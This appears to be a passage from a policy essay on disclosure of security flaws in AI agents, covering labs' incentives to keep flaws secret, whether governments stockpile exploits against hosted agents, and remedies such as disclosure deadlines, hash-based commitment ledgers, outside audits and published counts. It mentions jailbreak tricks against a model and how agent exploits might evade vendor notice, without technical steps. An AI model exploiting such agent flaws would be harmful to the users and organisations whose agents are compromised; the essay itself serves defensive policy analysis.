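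A lab has more reason to keep a flaw secret when it has no complete fix. A warning might persuade customers to restrict the agent or cancel their subscriptions, while silence does the lab no harm until an outsider finds the flaw. A high rediscovery rate weakens this incentive. If someone else finds a third of such flaws within 90 days, the lab should expect about a four in five chance that someone else will find any given flaw within a year, and customers may then ask how long the lab had known.

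A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's agent could report it, publish it to damage the rival, or keep it secret. Publishing is risky because similar agents tend to share patterns, so the lab may reveal a weakness in its own product. Labs already publicise some weaknesses in competitors' models, as Anthropic did when it described how easily tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. GLM-5.3 was downloadable, so nobody could recall it, and the warning was useful to the public as well as to Anthropic.

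Existing policies don't fully cover these cases. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to flaws that the company finds in open-source software and in closed software it has permission to test, so it would cover a rival's closed agent only if the rival had agreed to the testing. The policy does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, which has separate rules for those.

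#### Is anyone stockpiling flaws in agents?

None of the policies, leaks and disclosures described here shows a government or lab deliberately keeping an unfixed flaw in an AI agent for later use. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because a government would classify any flaws it kept, and the tools the Shadow Brokers leaked date from before companies used agents.

Spies would want to exploit an agent with access to a ministry's mail, but exploits for hosted agents are probably poor candidates for long-term stockpiling. The vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and a routine model update may break an exploit even if the vendor doesn't know about the flaw. If others would take 222 days on average to find the flaw, and an update would break the exploit after 120 days on average, the exploit would last an expected 78 days before one or the other happened. Every use also passes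 through the vendor's servers, where staff might notice it. A government would therefore have more reason to use such an exploit quickly, or to collect general attack patterns that survive updates and work on several agents.

### Ways to limit secret holding

#### Automatic deadlines

A deadline set in advance takes the decision away from people who might benefit from delay, but it works only if missing it has a fixed consequence. Anthropic's overdue flaws show that a lab can have a clear limit and still fail to act on it. A lab could give each report to an outside coordinator at the start, with instructions to publish on the due date unless the coordinator agrees to an extension. Attackers would then have a reason to steal the coordinator's collection, so the reports should be encrypted in a way that prevents the coordinator from opening them before that date.

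Governments are unlikely to accept a rule that forces them to publish flaws, but they could accept regular mandatory reviews. The time between reviews should depend on the estimated discovery rate, so that the board reconsiders a flaw before the chance of rediscovery passes an agreed limit, such as 10%. A new public model or a published flaw of the same type should trigger an immediate review.

#### Dated cryptographic commitments

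A lab can keep a flaw secret and still prove later that it knew about it. It writes a description of the flaw and runs it through a *hash function*, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, and changing one letter of the document gives a different string. The lab publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can then check that they match.

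Anthropic does this for its findings in open-source software, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries in November. According to Anthropic, each document includes the flaw's location, technical details and steps to reproduce it. This detail helps keep the flaw secret, because an outsider could guess a very short description and check the guess against the string.

The ledger is an incomplete record of how long Anthropic has kept flaws secret. The commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day an entry was first published. An independent timestamp would fix this. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the string and the date, so they can't check the reason. Outsiders also can't tell from the ledger whether Anthropic has left flaws out.

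Researchers also can't tell from the strings alone whether two labs hold the same flaw, because the labs would describe it differently. Once both labs publish their documents, researchers can compare the dates and measure the time between discoveries. VulnCheck, a security company, used Anthropic's ledger in a similar way to identify an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. Ledgers with independent dates from several labs would provide much better evidence on rediscovery than maintainers' impressions.

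#### Outside audit

An auditor with access to a lab's internal records could find flaws missing from the ledger and check the lab's explanation for each delay. The six security firms that review Anthropic's findings do not fill this role, because they work for the company and see only what it sends them. An audit should also cover flaws in the lab's own agents, which outsiders are least likely to discover once the lab has fixed them.

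A government's auditor should have no interest in using the flaws. The NSA runs the secretariat of the Equities Process and is also one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret. An inspector general or a legislative committee could compare the board's past estimates of rediscovery with what happened later. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, so auditors should inspect the records on site and not take copies.

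#### Published counts

Publishing counts of flaws reveals little to attackers and is the easiest of these remedies to adopt, but the counts are useful only if they include the flaws kept secret. In an unclassified summary for 2023, the US government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had reviewed in an earlier year. It did not report how many it kept, so outsiders can't tell whether those 39 were nearly all the flaws it held or a small fraction.

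A better annual report would give the number of flaws held at the end of the year, how long the holder had kept them, how many had passed a deadline, and how many somebody else had found in the meantime. The last figure would be the public's first direct measure of how often others rediscover the flaws a government holds. A government that holds very few flaws could publish ranges so that a change of one doesn't reveal a particular operation.

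Labs could publish the same figures for their own agents, including flaws they fixed on their servers without an advisory. Microsoft published a notice about its SearchLeak fix even though customers had nothing to install.
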